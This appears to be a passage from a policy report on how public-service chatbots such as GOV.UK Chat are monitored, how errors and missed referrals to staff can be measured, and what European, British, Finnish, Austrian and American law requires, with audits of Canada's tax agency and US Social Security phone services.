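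Editing the page won't help if the model ignored a condition that was already there. The team then has to change something more general, such as the search or the model's instructions. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at specific queries, because every change has to work across the whole of GOV.UK's guidance. That is sensible, but it can leave a known error in place for longer. NAV's staff, by contrast, can write a new prepared answer for Frida.

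The last resort is to switch the chatbot off. *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, a page for government developers, explains that an administrator with two specific permissions can do this through a settings form, leaving a comment to record the reason. This should take minutes if someone with access is on duty and knows about the problem. The instructions don't cover who makes the decision or how serious an error has to be to justify it.

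The switch turns off the whole chatbot for app users, and the instructions don't describe a way to turn off a single topic. If the chatbot kept giving wrong answers about childcare, officials might have to choose between leaving it running and losing its correct answers on everything else. A new guardrail rule might block the topic, but developers would need time to write and test it.

### The user as reviewer

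British public bodies publish algorithmic transparency records, which describe their tools under standard headings. Under "Human review", DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat mentions only users checking the linked pages. Staff on the AI team are responsible for monitoring and analysing the chatbot's responses, but the record puts this in the section on data access. The entry on human review therefore leaves out the only reviewers who can look across many conversations.

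Under "Appeals and review", the department states that the tool makes no decisions, but gives no way to dispute a wrong answer. The record also describes a four-week test with no more than 2,000 users, and its update history lists only its publication in October 2025. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that by May 2026 the app had 563,000 registered users, all of whom could opt in to the chatbot. Relying on users to check answers themselves may be reasonable in a small trial, but at this scale the service needs evidence that they do so.

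In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and links to sources. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with a button below the chat or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Whether people checked the answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. Even counting AI tools, 28% of participants opened no other source. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

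People were not significantly more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. This is a serious problem for a service that relies on its users to catch mistakes, because if half of them check their answers, and do so equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, half the wrong answers go unchecked.

The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of visits to ordinary web pages, or about 20 visits for nearly 1,200 answers. GOV.UK Chat relies on similar links, but people may use them more often than participants did in the experiment, where a search button offered an easy alternative.

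Visiting more web pages did not make participants more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues think people often accepted a single source that agreed with the chatbot. The researchers also deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict or mislead, so a link to the correct government page should be more useful. The participants may not be typical, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

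In an experiment, participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". Early versions of GOV.UK Chat had an avatar and an emoji in the welcome message, partly to signal that the product was informal and experimental, according to Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). A friendly welcome is much milder than the style in the experiment, but designers should test whether it makes people less critical.

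An older trial gives some reason to doubt that warnings make people more careful. For the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), researchers gave about 5,000 people questions about a rent increase and a health problem in November 2023. Everyone had a government web page to help them, and four groups also had a chatbot, which was either basic, cartoon-style, full-page, or full-page with an explanation of the risks of AI. In both full-page groups, 59% agreed that AI was trustworthy, compared with 46% of people without a chatbot, so the explanation made no difference to trust.

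People with access to a chatbot also answered less accurately overall. The 40% of them who sent it a message did better than the rest, but they may have been more engaged to begin with. The trial used 2023 technology and didn't measure whether people checked sources, so it is better evidence about trust than about verification.

The Government Digital Service found that some early users of GOV.UK Chat thought its answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others believed they would spot any mistake. The team then added a series of messages about the risks for new users. In later testing, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, but they may not have opened any links to check the answers.

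Android users who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers, according to the app's March 2026 accessibility statement, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*.

### Language models as judges

A department can have a second language model assess every answer, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge may split an answer into separate claims and check each one against the passages the chatbot used. In testing, it can also compare the answer with an ideal one prepared in advance, as the Government Digital Service's tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* does. The tool can use Amazon's Nova models to judge answers written by Anthropic's Claude models. A Nova model may be less likely than another Claude model to repeat the writer's mistakes.

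When a member of the public asks a new question, a live judge has no ideal answer to compare with the chatbot's. It can check whether the cited page supports the £35,000 rule, but it may not notice that the person asking is an executor.

Little published evidence shows how closely these judges agree with experts on public service answers. The Government Digital Service uses both to assess GOV.UK Chat but does not appear to have published a figure for how closely they agree. In the CitizenQuery benchmark, a small model's checks agreed closely with human judgement, but the comparison covered only 100 outputs. The developer myndrws (2025) reports in *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* that an automated judge often failed good answers, apparently because they differed in length from the reference answers.

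A high rate of agreement can also mislead. Suppose experts mark 1,000 answers and find 100 bad ones. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time. A second judge catches 60 of the bad answers, wrongly fails 45 good ones, and agrees with the experts 91.5% of the time. The second judge is far more useful, although its agreement rate is only slightly higher. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0 for the first judge and about 0.54 for the second. A department should therefore ask what share of bad answers a judge catches and what share of good ones it fails.

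With those two shares, it can estimate the true error rate from the judge's flags:

error rate = (share flagged − share of good answers failed) ÷ (share of bad answers caught − share of good answers failed)

The second judge flags 60% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. If it flags 8% of next month's answers, the chatbot's estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or about 5.5%. Experts have to repeat the comparison when the chatbot, the judge or the mix of questions changes, because the 60% and 5% rates may change.

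To find missed referrals, a department could use the judge to list the facts that would change the answer and check whether the person had supplied them. Advisers would have to test this on real conversations first. Even a mediocre judge could help them decide which conversations to read.

### Estimating missed referrals from a sample

Staff can't find missed referrals by checking only the cases that reached them. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, the lower threshold sent 1,600 to staff and left 8,400 with the chatbot, including 120 that needed staff. A review of all 1,600 would find 920 needless referrals and none of the missed ones. The result would be the same if the chatbot had missed 1,200. A manager who saw only this review might well raise the threshold, which would leave more people without the help they needed.

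To find the missed cases, the service has to take a random sample of the 8,400. Advisers read each sampled conversation and decide whether it needed staff. Mixing in some referred cases and hiding the chatbot's decision helps to keep that decision from influencing the advisers.

The true rate of missed referrals in this example is 120 out of 8,400, or 1.4%, so a sample of 300 would contain about four on average. About 95% of such samples would contain between one and eight.

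If the advisers find four missed referrals, their estimate is 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 3.4%. Across all 8,400 conversations, that is between about 30 and 280 missed referrals. Staff already know that 680 of the referrals were correct, so they can also estimate the chatbot's sensitivity at 86%, though it could plausibly be from 71% to 96%.

A larger sample gives a narrower range. If advisers read 1,200 conversations and found 17 missed referrals, the range would be about 0.8% to 2.3%. To make it about half as wide, they would have to read four times as many conversations. A service could spread this work over several months, as long as it didn't change the chatbot much in the meantime.

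If 300 conversations contain no missed referrals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 84 people among the 8,400. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the true rate, and this falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

These calculations assume that the advisers judge every case correctly. If they wrongly marked 2% of the routine conversations as needing staff, they would add about six false cases to the four real ones. A second adviser should therefore check every case that the first one marks.

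Advisers reading the logs will also miss people who left out the important fact. An executor who never mentions the death, for example, looks like any other pensioner. The chatbot could ask a random sample of users, before they leave, whether the question was about themselves and whether the answer settled it, but some would ignore the questions and others would wrongly think the matter was settled. The number of missed referrals found in the logs is therefore likely to be too low.

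### Sampling risky topics more heavily

With a simple random sample, advisers spend most of their time reading routine conversations. The service can instead group conversations by topic and have advisers read a larger share from topics where missed referrals are more common or more harmful. Suppose 1,500 of the 8,400 conversations are about bereavement, housing or disability benefits, and these include 90 of the 120 missed referrals.

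| | Risky topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations not referred | 1,500 | 6,900 |
| Missed referrals | 90 | 30 |
| Conversations sampled | 150 | 150 |
| Missed referrals expected in the sample | 9 | 0.7 |
| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 10 | 46 |

A simple sample of 300 conversations would include only about 54 on the risky topics, with about three missed referrals. Reading 150 conversations on those topics should reveal about nine missed referrals, which gives staff more examples to learn from.

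The service then has to weight the results. If advisers find nine missed referrals in the risky topics and one elsewhere, the estimated total is 9 × 10 + 1 × 46, or 136. Treating the sample as a simple random one would give 280, because it deliberately over-represents risky conversations.

Splitting the sample evenly also makes the overall estimate somewhat more precise. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate typically varies by chance, falls from about 57 missed referrals to 46. If advisers instead read 250 risky conversations and only 50 others, the standard error rises to about 67, because each missed referral found among those 50 would count as 138 in the estimate. A service most concerned about harm in the risky topics might still prefer that split.

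The other topics always need some sampling, because the software may well file an executor's question about "Dad's heating payment" under routine heating payments. An adviser can find the misfiled question only if the service samples that topic.

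## What the law requires

European, British and American rules on automation in government mostly apply to decisions about people, while most public service chatbots only give information. Three cases show the effect. In the first, a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that a childcare scheme has no income limit. In the second, a chatbot can't answer a woman's question about a benefit and gives her no way to reach staff, so she misses the deadline to claim. In the third, software closes a man's disability benefit claim before any official reads it. The man has the strongest legal protection of the three, and the woman usually has the weakest.

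### A chatbot gives the wrong rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the decision and protect the person's rights. Public authorities generally have to rely on such a law, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a bill on automated advice.

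Article 22 would not usually help the parent, because the chatbot told her a rule and the agency that runs the scheme will decide on her application later. British law has the same gap. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the equivalent rules only if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

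In the United States, the main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government programmes, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). A footnote quoted in the federal personnel office's memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* says that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area "without meeting the definition". A chatbot that explains benefit rules could well be such a case.

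Advice can count as a decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Finnish Government applies similar reasoning to chatbots that act as gatekeepers. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she has no right to a benefit and she doesn't apply, the financial effect may be serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

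Two Finnish rulings come even closer to treating a missed referral as a decision. They concerned software that would have used patient data to help health staff identify people who needed care. The deputy data protection ombudsman found that the software would probably make Article 22 decisions about the patients it did not pass to a professional for a closer look. The Finnish Government concludes that an authority may not introduce advice with such effects unless a law specifically allows it. Authorities therefore have to consider, before launching a chatbot, what happens to the people it doesn't refer.

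### What the EU AI Act adds

One rule in the EU's AI Act covers almost every public service chatbot. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 doesn't require the chatbot's answers to be right.

The Act's duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make most of these systems high-risk, including student admissions, emergency patient triage, law enforcement, migration and assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The Finnish Government points out that tax, customs, population records and business permits are not on the list. A tax chatbot is therefore not normally subject to the high-risk rules, even if a wrong answer could cost someone thousands of euros.

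Under Article 6, a chatbot in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A benefits chatbot that repeats published rules could probably use it. A chatbot that uses a claimant's income, rent and family details to tell her she doesn't qualify would have a much weaker case, even if its operator describes the result as information.

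The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which can include health chatbots, they start on 2 August 2028.

### Rules written for advice

Since May 2023, section 6a of Finland's Act on the Provision of Digital Services has allowed an authority's chatbot to give advice only if the authority has checked the content and language in advance. In practice, this limited chatbots to ready-made answers, as the Finnish Ministry of Justice (2026) noted in its comments on the reform. Lawmakers intended this restriction because they could not yet say which official would be responsible for an AI-written answer.

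The bill of June 2026 would allow generative AI and replace the advance check of every answer with duties on the authority. Before launch, officials would have to assess how likely the chatbot is to give wrong information and how this would affect people. This likelihood and effect are roughly p and L in the referral rule. They would also have to assess whether the chatbot could discriminate. Once it is running, they would have to monitor it and promptly correct any error that could endanger someone's legal rights.

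The authority would also have to document its main measures and name the people responsible for them. Those people could face criminal liability for breaching their official duties, even if they were public employees who were not formally officials. The bill sets no maximum error rate, so an authority could assess errors as required and still launch a chatbot that makes many of them.

The Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman (2026) considered rules on automated advice necessary in principle. The government wants the proposed law to take effect on 1 January 2027 or soon afterwards. In June 2026, the Constitutional Law Committee was still choosing experts to hear, according to minutes from the Finnish Parliament (2026). An existing chatbot would stay under the old rules until an authority made more than minor changes to it.

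The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, has given American agencies detailed but non-binding advice on the same subject. Its *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that simplified answers can misstate the law. It recommends that agencies let users keep a dated record of the conversation and put them in contact with a human representative if the tool can't answer. It also recommends that agencies consider whether someone who relied on the tool in good faith should be spared a penalty. The recommendation predates ChatGPT, but the parent would have the same problem with a prewritten answer.

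### Whether a person can rely on the answer

The rules above mostly cover how authorities should run a chatbot. Recovering losses caused by a chatbot's mistake is a separate matter, and it can be hard under Finnish law. Suppose an authority's chatbot wrongly tells a woman in Tampere that her income is too high for a housing benefit. She learns the truth and applies eight months later, having lost €2,400.

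She could ask the authority to pay for the missing months. The Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to advise their customers and to protect legitimate expectations, but only expectations that have a basis in law. The chatbot's mistake doesn't change the conditions for the benefit or the rules on backdating.

Finnish tax law gives somewhat more protection. If a question is open to interpretation and the taxpayer followed the tax authority's instructions in good faith, the authority generally has to settle it in the taxpayer's favour. A plain income limit is not open to interpretation, so the rule gives the least protection when a chatbot makes a clear error, such as misstating that limit.

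The woman could also seek compensation under the Tort Liability Act. If the authority was exercising public power when it gave the advice, she can claim for purely financial loss. However, the authority isn't liable if it met the standards that could reasonably be expected, given the nature and purpose of the task. The Finnish Government notes that the original drafters thought this limit especially important for advice.

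If the advice did not involve public power, the authority cannot use that defence. But courts then compensate purely financial loss only if a crime caused it or there are especially weighty reasons. The Finnish Government considers the case law unclear and thinks advice probably only rarely involves public power. The woman's €2,400 is a purely financial loss, so she could easily lose whether or not the advice involved public power.

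She also has to show that someone was at fault, although no official wrote the answer. The bill would help, because she could argue that the authority failed to assess the risk or left a known error uncorrected. Her case would be weakest if a carefully monitored chatbot had made a single mistake. She also needs proof of what the chatbot told her, so it matters that both the current law and the bill require that users be able to save the conversation.

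American claimants may have even less chance. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security Administration official had wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible for a benefit, and she left without applying. The Supreme Court refused to order extra back payments because she had not filed the written application that the rules required. A claimant who fails to apply because a chatbot gave her the same wrong answer is unlikely to do better.

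### No route to staff and a missed deadline

Article 14 of the AI Act, headed "Human oversight", requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people oversee the system on the organisation's behalf, and Article 14 gives users, such as the woman who missed her deadline, no right to speak to them. A benefits office could comply by having a well-trained official who can stop the chatbot, without giving the public a telephone number.

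Article 22 doesn't help her either, because nobody has made a decision about her claim. American federal rules have the same limit. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI and remedies or appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, but she has no decision to appeal.

The Biden administration's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, told agencies to let people opt out of certain AI systems in favour of a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 does not include this instruction, and no successor appears to have restored it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still uses M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI and requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

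Finland's law comes closest to addressing the woman's problem. Under the current section 6a, an authority that uses a chatbot must let people contact a member of its staff to continue their business. The bill would still require authorities to offer contact with a human for advice. This duty would apply to every automated advice service the law covers, even if the service is not high-risk and no decision follows.

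The proposed section requires only an opportunity to make contact. It doesn't mention handover, opening hours or waiting times, so a telephone number might be enough. A user who was given no contact details could point to a clear breach, but a breach would be much harder to show if she was given a number and waited on hold until the office closed.

A separate Finnish proposal would give patients a stronger right. The regional health authorities could automate the assessment of whether people need care and how urgently, but patients could always ask a health professional for an assessment, according to Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026). Patients whom the software has wrongly reassured are unlikely to ask. In July 2026, the council that reviews draft laws asked the government to examine more closely how errors would affect patients'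 safety and legal rights.

People in Britain appear to have no general right to speak to an official instead of a chatbot. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which could mean a telephone line for someone who can't use a chatbot. Tax law cancels a late-filing penalty if the taxpayer had a reasonable excuse. Repeated failed attempts to reach staff might count as one, but the taxpayer would need evidence of them. The exception doesn't restore a lost benefit.

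Authorities can remove the risk of missed claim deadlines by providing benefits without an application. In September 2026, the lower house of Austria's parliament passed a law that would let authorities do this for some benefits, with the existing automatic family allowance as a model. The same law provides a legal basis for chatbots that help people file applications, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

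### Software closes a claim

Closing a person's disability claim changes their legal position, so the rules on decisions apply. In the EU, an authority may let software close the claim alone only if a law authorises this and protects the claimant's rights. Finland allows fully automated decisions only where no part of the case needs individual judgement, and the software must follow rules that officials have written and approved.

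Austria's new law is broader because it also covers decisions that involve discretion, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*. A person who receives an automated decision has two weeks to object, without having to give reasons, and the objection cancels the decision retroactively. The upper house still had to approve the law, a step Heute described as a formality.

This safeguard is generous to anyone who reads the letter in time, because they don't have to find the error or explain it, but two weeks may be too short for someone in hospital. Opposition politicians complained that the objection was the only protection. The minister replied that authorities would automate only mass decisions in areas chosen in advance, such as fee notices and tax, according to Krone's *Regierung ebnet Weg für KI in der Verwaltung*.

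The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules don't apply to decisions made before that date. The old prohibition with exceptions has become what the ICO calls "a right of challenge with safeguards", as reported in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An organisation generally has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

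The man may have more protection than most people, because a disability claim involves health data and UK law still restricts fully automated decisions that use sensitive data. To make such a decision, a benefits department would normally need either his explicit consent or both legal authority and a reason of substantial public interest.

These protections apply only to fully automated decisions, which the new law defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same phrase appears in the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which also require organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the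 authority to change it.

Suppose the software sends an official 200 proposed closures each morning, and she approves them all in ten minutes. She has the authority to refuse any of them, but only three seconds to consider each one. Her involvement would be hard to call meaningful. If it does count as meaningful, the department no longer owes the man the four safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

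The ICO's guidance on this point, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a draft from 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expects the final version later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

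From December 2027, the AI Act will apply if AI closes a benefits claim in an EU country, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The Act generally won't apply to a simple timer that closes any claim after 30 days without a reply, like the one that closes pothole reports in Atlanta. Software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act. A timer could harm the claimant as much as AI could, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between them.

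In the United States, AI software that closes federal benefit claims would probably count as high-impact. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document that such systems met the minimum requirements, and they must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

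All these laws treat human involvement as a protection. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion, or require human involvement to be meaningful. He found that they generally rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. The Los Angeles caseworkers who gave up correct answers for a chatbot's wrong ones are a later example.

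Green's other argument is political. If a human formally makes the final decision, an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to that person, and the law gives it little reason to ask whether it should use the system at all. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line official instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. The official with 200 closures to approve is exposed to this blame, and her approval makes the process look safer while barely helping the man.

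He proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the task and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. The ICO's draft guidance is meant to rule out rubber-stamping. Both improve on simply requiring a human, but an official who knows about automation bias can still miss errors, and only a test with known errors would show whether she catches them.

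Another reply is that people do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop*, by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), lists other roles, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility, and argues that lawmakers should specify which role they want a human to perform. A man who has lost a benefit may value an official who listens to him and explains the decision, even if she applies the rules no better than the software. This is a good reason to keep staff available, but it doesn't show that they make decisions more accurate.

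Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, would keep human overseers but argues that institutions should be designed assuming that some of them will be incompetent or have bad incentives. This extends Green's argument more than it rebuts it, since Green doesn't propose removing staff either. Both want someone to check whether the oversight works. A small council may not be able to afford trials and public hearings for a chatbot that gives out bin collection times, though a lighter process for low-risk uses would solve much of this problem.

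Green wrote about algorithms that support decisions, but his argument also applies to referral. A department can defend a weak chatbot by promising that staff remain available for complex cases, just as it can defend a weak algorithm by promising that an official will check it. Under his proposal, the department would have to show before launch how many of the people who need staff would be referred by the chatbot, and how many of them would reach a staff member. The Finnish bill moves in this direction by requiring a prior assessment of wrong answers. However, each authority would judge its own evidence, and the proposed sections don't require it to publish the assessment or measure missed referrals.

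## Whether people who need staff reach them and get right answers

Even when a chatbot refers someone who needs staff and that person gets through, the adviser may give a wrong answer. Losses at the three steps combine, so the overall result can be poor even if no single step looks disastrous. In an invented example, a chatbot refers 80% of the people who need staff, 60% of those reach an adviser, and advisers are right 85% of the time. Only about 41% of the people who needed staff get a right answer from them.

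### What the usual measures count

How a conversation ends is the easiest thing to measure. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching staff, and the transfer rate is the share that reach them. Neither rate shows whether a person who left had got an answer or given up.

Suppose a benefits chatbot has 1,000 conversations a month, and the department moves the "speak to an adviser" button from the first screen to a second menu, where fewer people find it.

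| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot settled the question | 750 | 750 |
| Person reached staff | 150 | 90 |
| Person gave up | 100 | 160 |
| Transfer rate | 15% | 9% |
| Containment rate | 85% | 91% |
| Settled or reached staff | 90% | 84% |

After the change, 60 more people gave up. Containment rose by six points, so a manager who saw only that figure would conclude that the chatbot had improved.

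The repeat contact rate, the share of people who come back within a week or so, could reveal some of the 60. But to measure this, the department has to match an anonymous chat with a later telephone call, which it often can't do. The rate also can't distinguish people who give up and never make contact again from people who got the right answer.

Satisfaction scores depend on who gets the survey. If it appears at the end of a conversation, most people who gave up won't see it. People can also be wrong about whether a tool helped them. Arundel (2025), in *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact*, cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them 20% more productive, when they had taken 19% longer.

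A resolution rate depends on what counts as resolved. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she can't claim a benefit, she may well tick "yes, this answered my question".

The most useful measure is the outcome, such as whether a person received the benefit they were entitled to. It is also the slowest and most expensive to collect, because someone has to establish what the person was entitled to and then find out what they received.

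### Access to staff at Canada's tax agency

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) covers access to staff and the accuracy of their answers. The agency has eight contact centres for questions about personal tax, benefits and business tax. Auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025, listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls, and analysed the agency's data.

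In the year to March 2025, the centres received 32.2 million calls and agents answered 10.4 million of them. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as the year before. The agency aimed to answer 65% of these calls within 15 minutes but answered 18%.

In autumn 2024, the agency brought back "call deflection", which sends callers to automated services without offering them an agent. It deflected 8.6 million calls that year, up from 1.4 million the year before, and abandoned calls rose from 5.2 million to 7.6 million. As a result, the share of calls that ended without reaching staff rose from 50% to 68%. A chatbot manager judged on containment, the share of contacts handled without staff, could have presented the same change as a success.

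These are shares of calls, and many people rang more than once. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for the agency's appearance before Parliament, reports 25 to 32 million calls a year from 16 to 17 million different callers. Even if every answered call came from a different person, at most about two-thirds of callers could have spoken to an agent. Some of the rest wanted only the automated service. HMRC's advisers answered a larger share of calls in 2023–24, but still fewer than half.

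The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its surveys covered fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who had failed to reach an agent. Annual complaints about the contact centres rose by 145% over three years, to 4,104. This is weak evidence too, because complaints were few compared with the 10 million answered calls, although most people with a bad experience probably don't file one.

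An earlier case shows how a performance target can make access worse. In 2017, the agency aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. To achieve this, it kept many callers out of the queue with a busy signal or a message to try again later, so they weren't counted in the waiting times.

The agency accepted the findings and began a 100-day improvement plan in September 2025. It kept 850 agents whose contracts were ending and planned to rehire about 400 more. By its own figures, the share of calls answered rose from 37% around the start of July to 70% in mid-September. Neither period falls in the spring tax season, when demand is likely to be much higher.

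### Whether Canadian staff gave better answers

In their test calls, the auditors asked general questions like those a chatbot might receive. The recorded calls also included questions about the caller's own account. The table shows how often agents answered accurately.

| | Test calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
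| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

In the briefing, the agency called the 167 calls a small sample. It also applied the 17% to all of them, although that figure covers only individual taxes. The choice of questions probably matters more than the number of calls. The auditors asked at most five questions, so one hard question that most agents got wrong could lower the score a lot. Agents did better on the general questions in the recordings, but there were probably only about ten such calls in each area.

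The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six questions, two from each area. Charlie got two right, while other AI tools publicly available online got five right. CJME, a Canadian radio station, quotes the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, as calling Charlie "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" for personal tax questions.

This comparison is unfair to the agents because it sets Charlie's 33% across three areas against the agents' 17% in their worst area. If all three areas count equally, as they did for Charlie, agents were right 42% of the time. Six questions are also far too few to rank anyone. With two right answers out of six, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

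The result is also weak evidence about newer chatbots. The agency has a separate generative chatbot and planned to expand its coverage in November 2025 from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. Charlie had cost more than $18 million to develop and operate, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025).

For referral, the agents' results matter more than Charlie's. The chance that staff are wrong, q in the rule for setting a threshold, was 0.83 in the test calls and 0.5 in the recordings for general questions about individual taxes. At 0.83, any chatbot that was right more than 17% of the time would keep the question under the rule. For questions about a caller's own tax account, q was only 0.07, and Charlie couldn't answer those at all. Referral was therefore most useful for questions that required information only staff could see.

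However, many of the account questions were simple, such as checking the status of an application or explaining an error code, and 45% concerned problems with the agency's online portal. An agent who can read a status from a screen may still struggle with an executor's question, which requires both checking the record and knowing an obscure rule. The 93% therefore doesn't show that staff are good at the complex cases that departments promise to leave to them.

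Agents also had little incentive to look up a difficult rule. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of their performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%, so spending ten more minutes checking an answer could lower an agent's overall score.

The agency's own quality reviewers reported 94% accuracy in 2024–25. The Auditor General's team rechecked a sample of 51 reviews and mostly agreed on accuracy, but found many more incomplete answers. In business tax, the agency had rated every sampled call accurate and complete, but the auditors considered only half of them complete. They also found that when a reviewer identified a wrong answer, nobody corrected the information the caller received. The agency promised to give accuracy more weight and to finish reviewing its evaluation system by September 2026.

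### "Served" callers at US Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, uses an AI tool to answer 74 common questions on its national telephone line. Automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) audited the statistics for the agency's phone line that year. Of about 94 million calls, automation handled 35 million and employees handled 33 million. The other 25 million or so ended without service because callers hung up, missed or never received a callback, or heard a busy message.

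The agency adds the first two groups together and reports that it "served" 68 million callers. It counts the 35 million as served because they got an automated response or completed a task and didn't go on to an employee. Someone who heard the answer to the wrong question and hung up could apparently count as served. The auditors checked the statistics but not the answers, so the share of these callers who got what they needed is unknown.

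A post-call survey found that 87% of respondents had their issue resolved at first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation couldn't take this survey, though they could leave feedback on the website. Even if the 87% rate applied to all calls that employees handled, it would cover about 29 million calls, or 31% of the total.

The published waiting time also leaves out some of the time callers wait. The agency's main measure is the average speed of answer, which fell to seven minutes in September 2025. Callers who accept the first offer of a callback count as waiting zero minutes. If one person holds for 21 minutes and two others each wait an hour for a callback, the average speed of answer is seven minutes. In September, callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour.

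The agency also cancelled callback requests that employees hadn't answered by the end of the day, rather than moving them to the next day's queue. The person would have to notice and start again.

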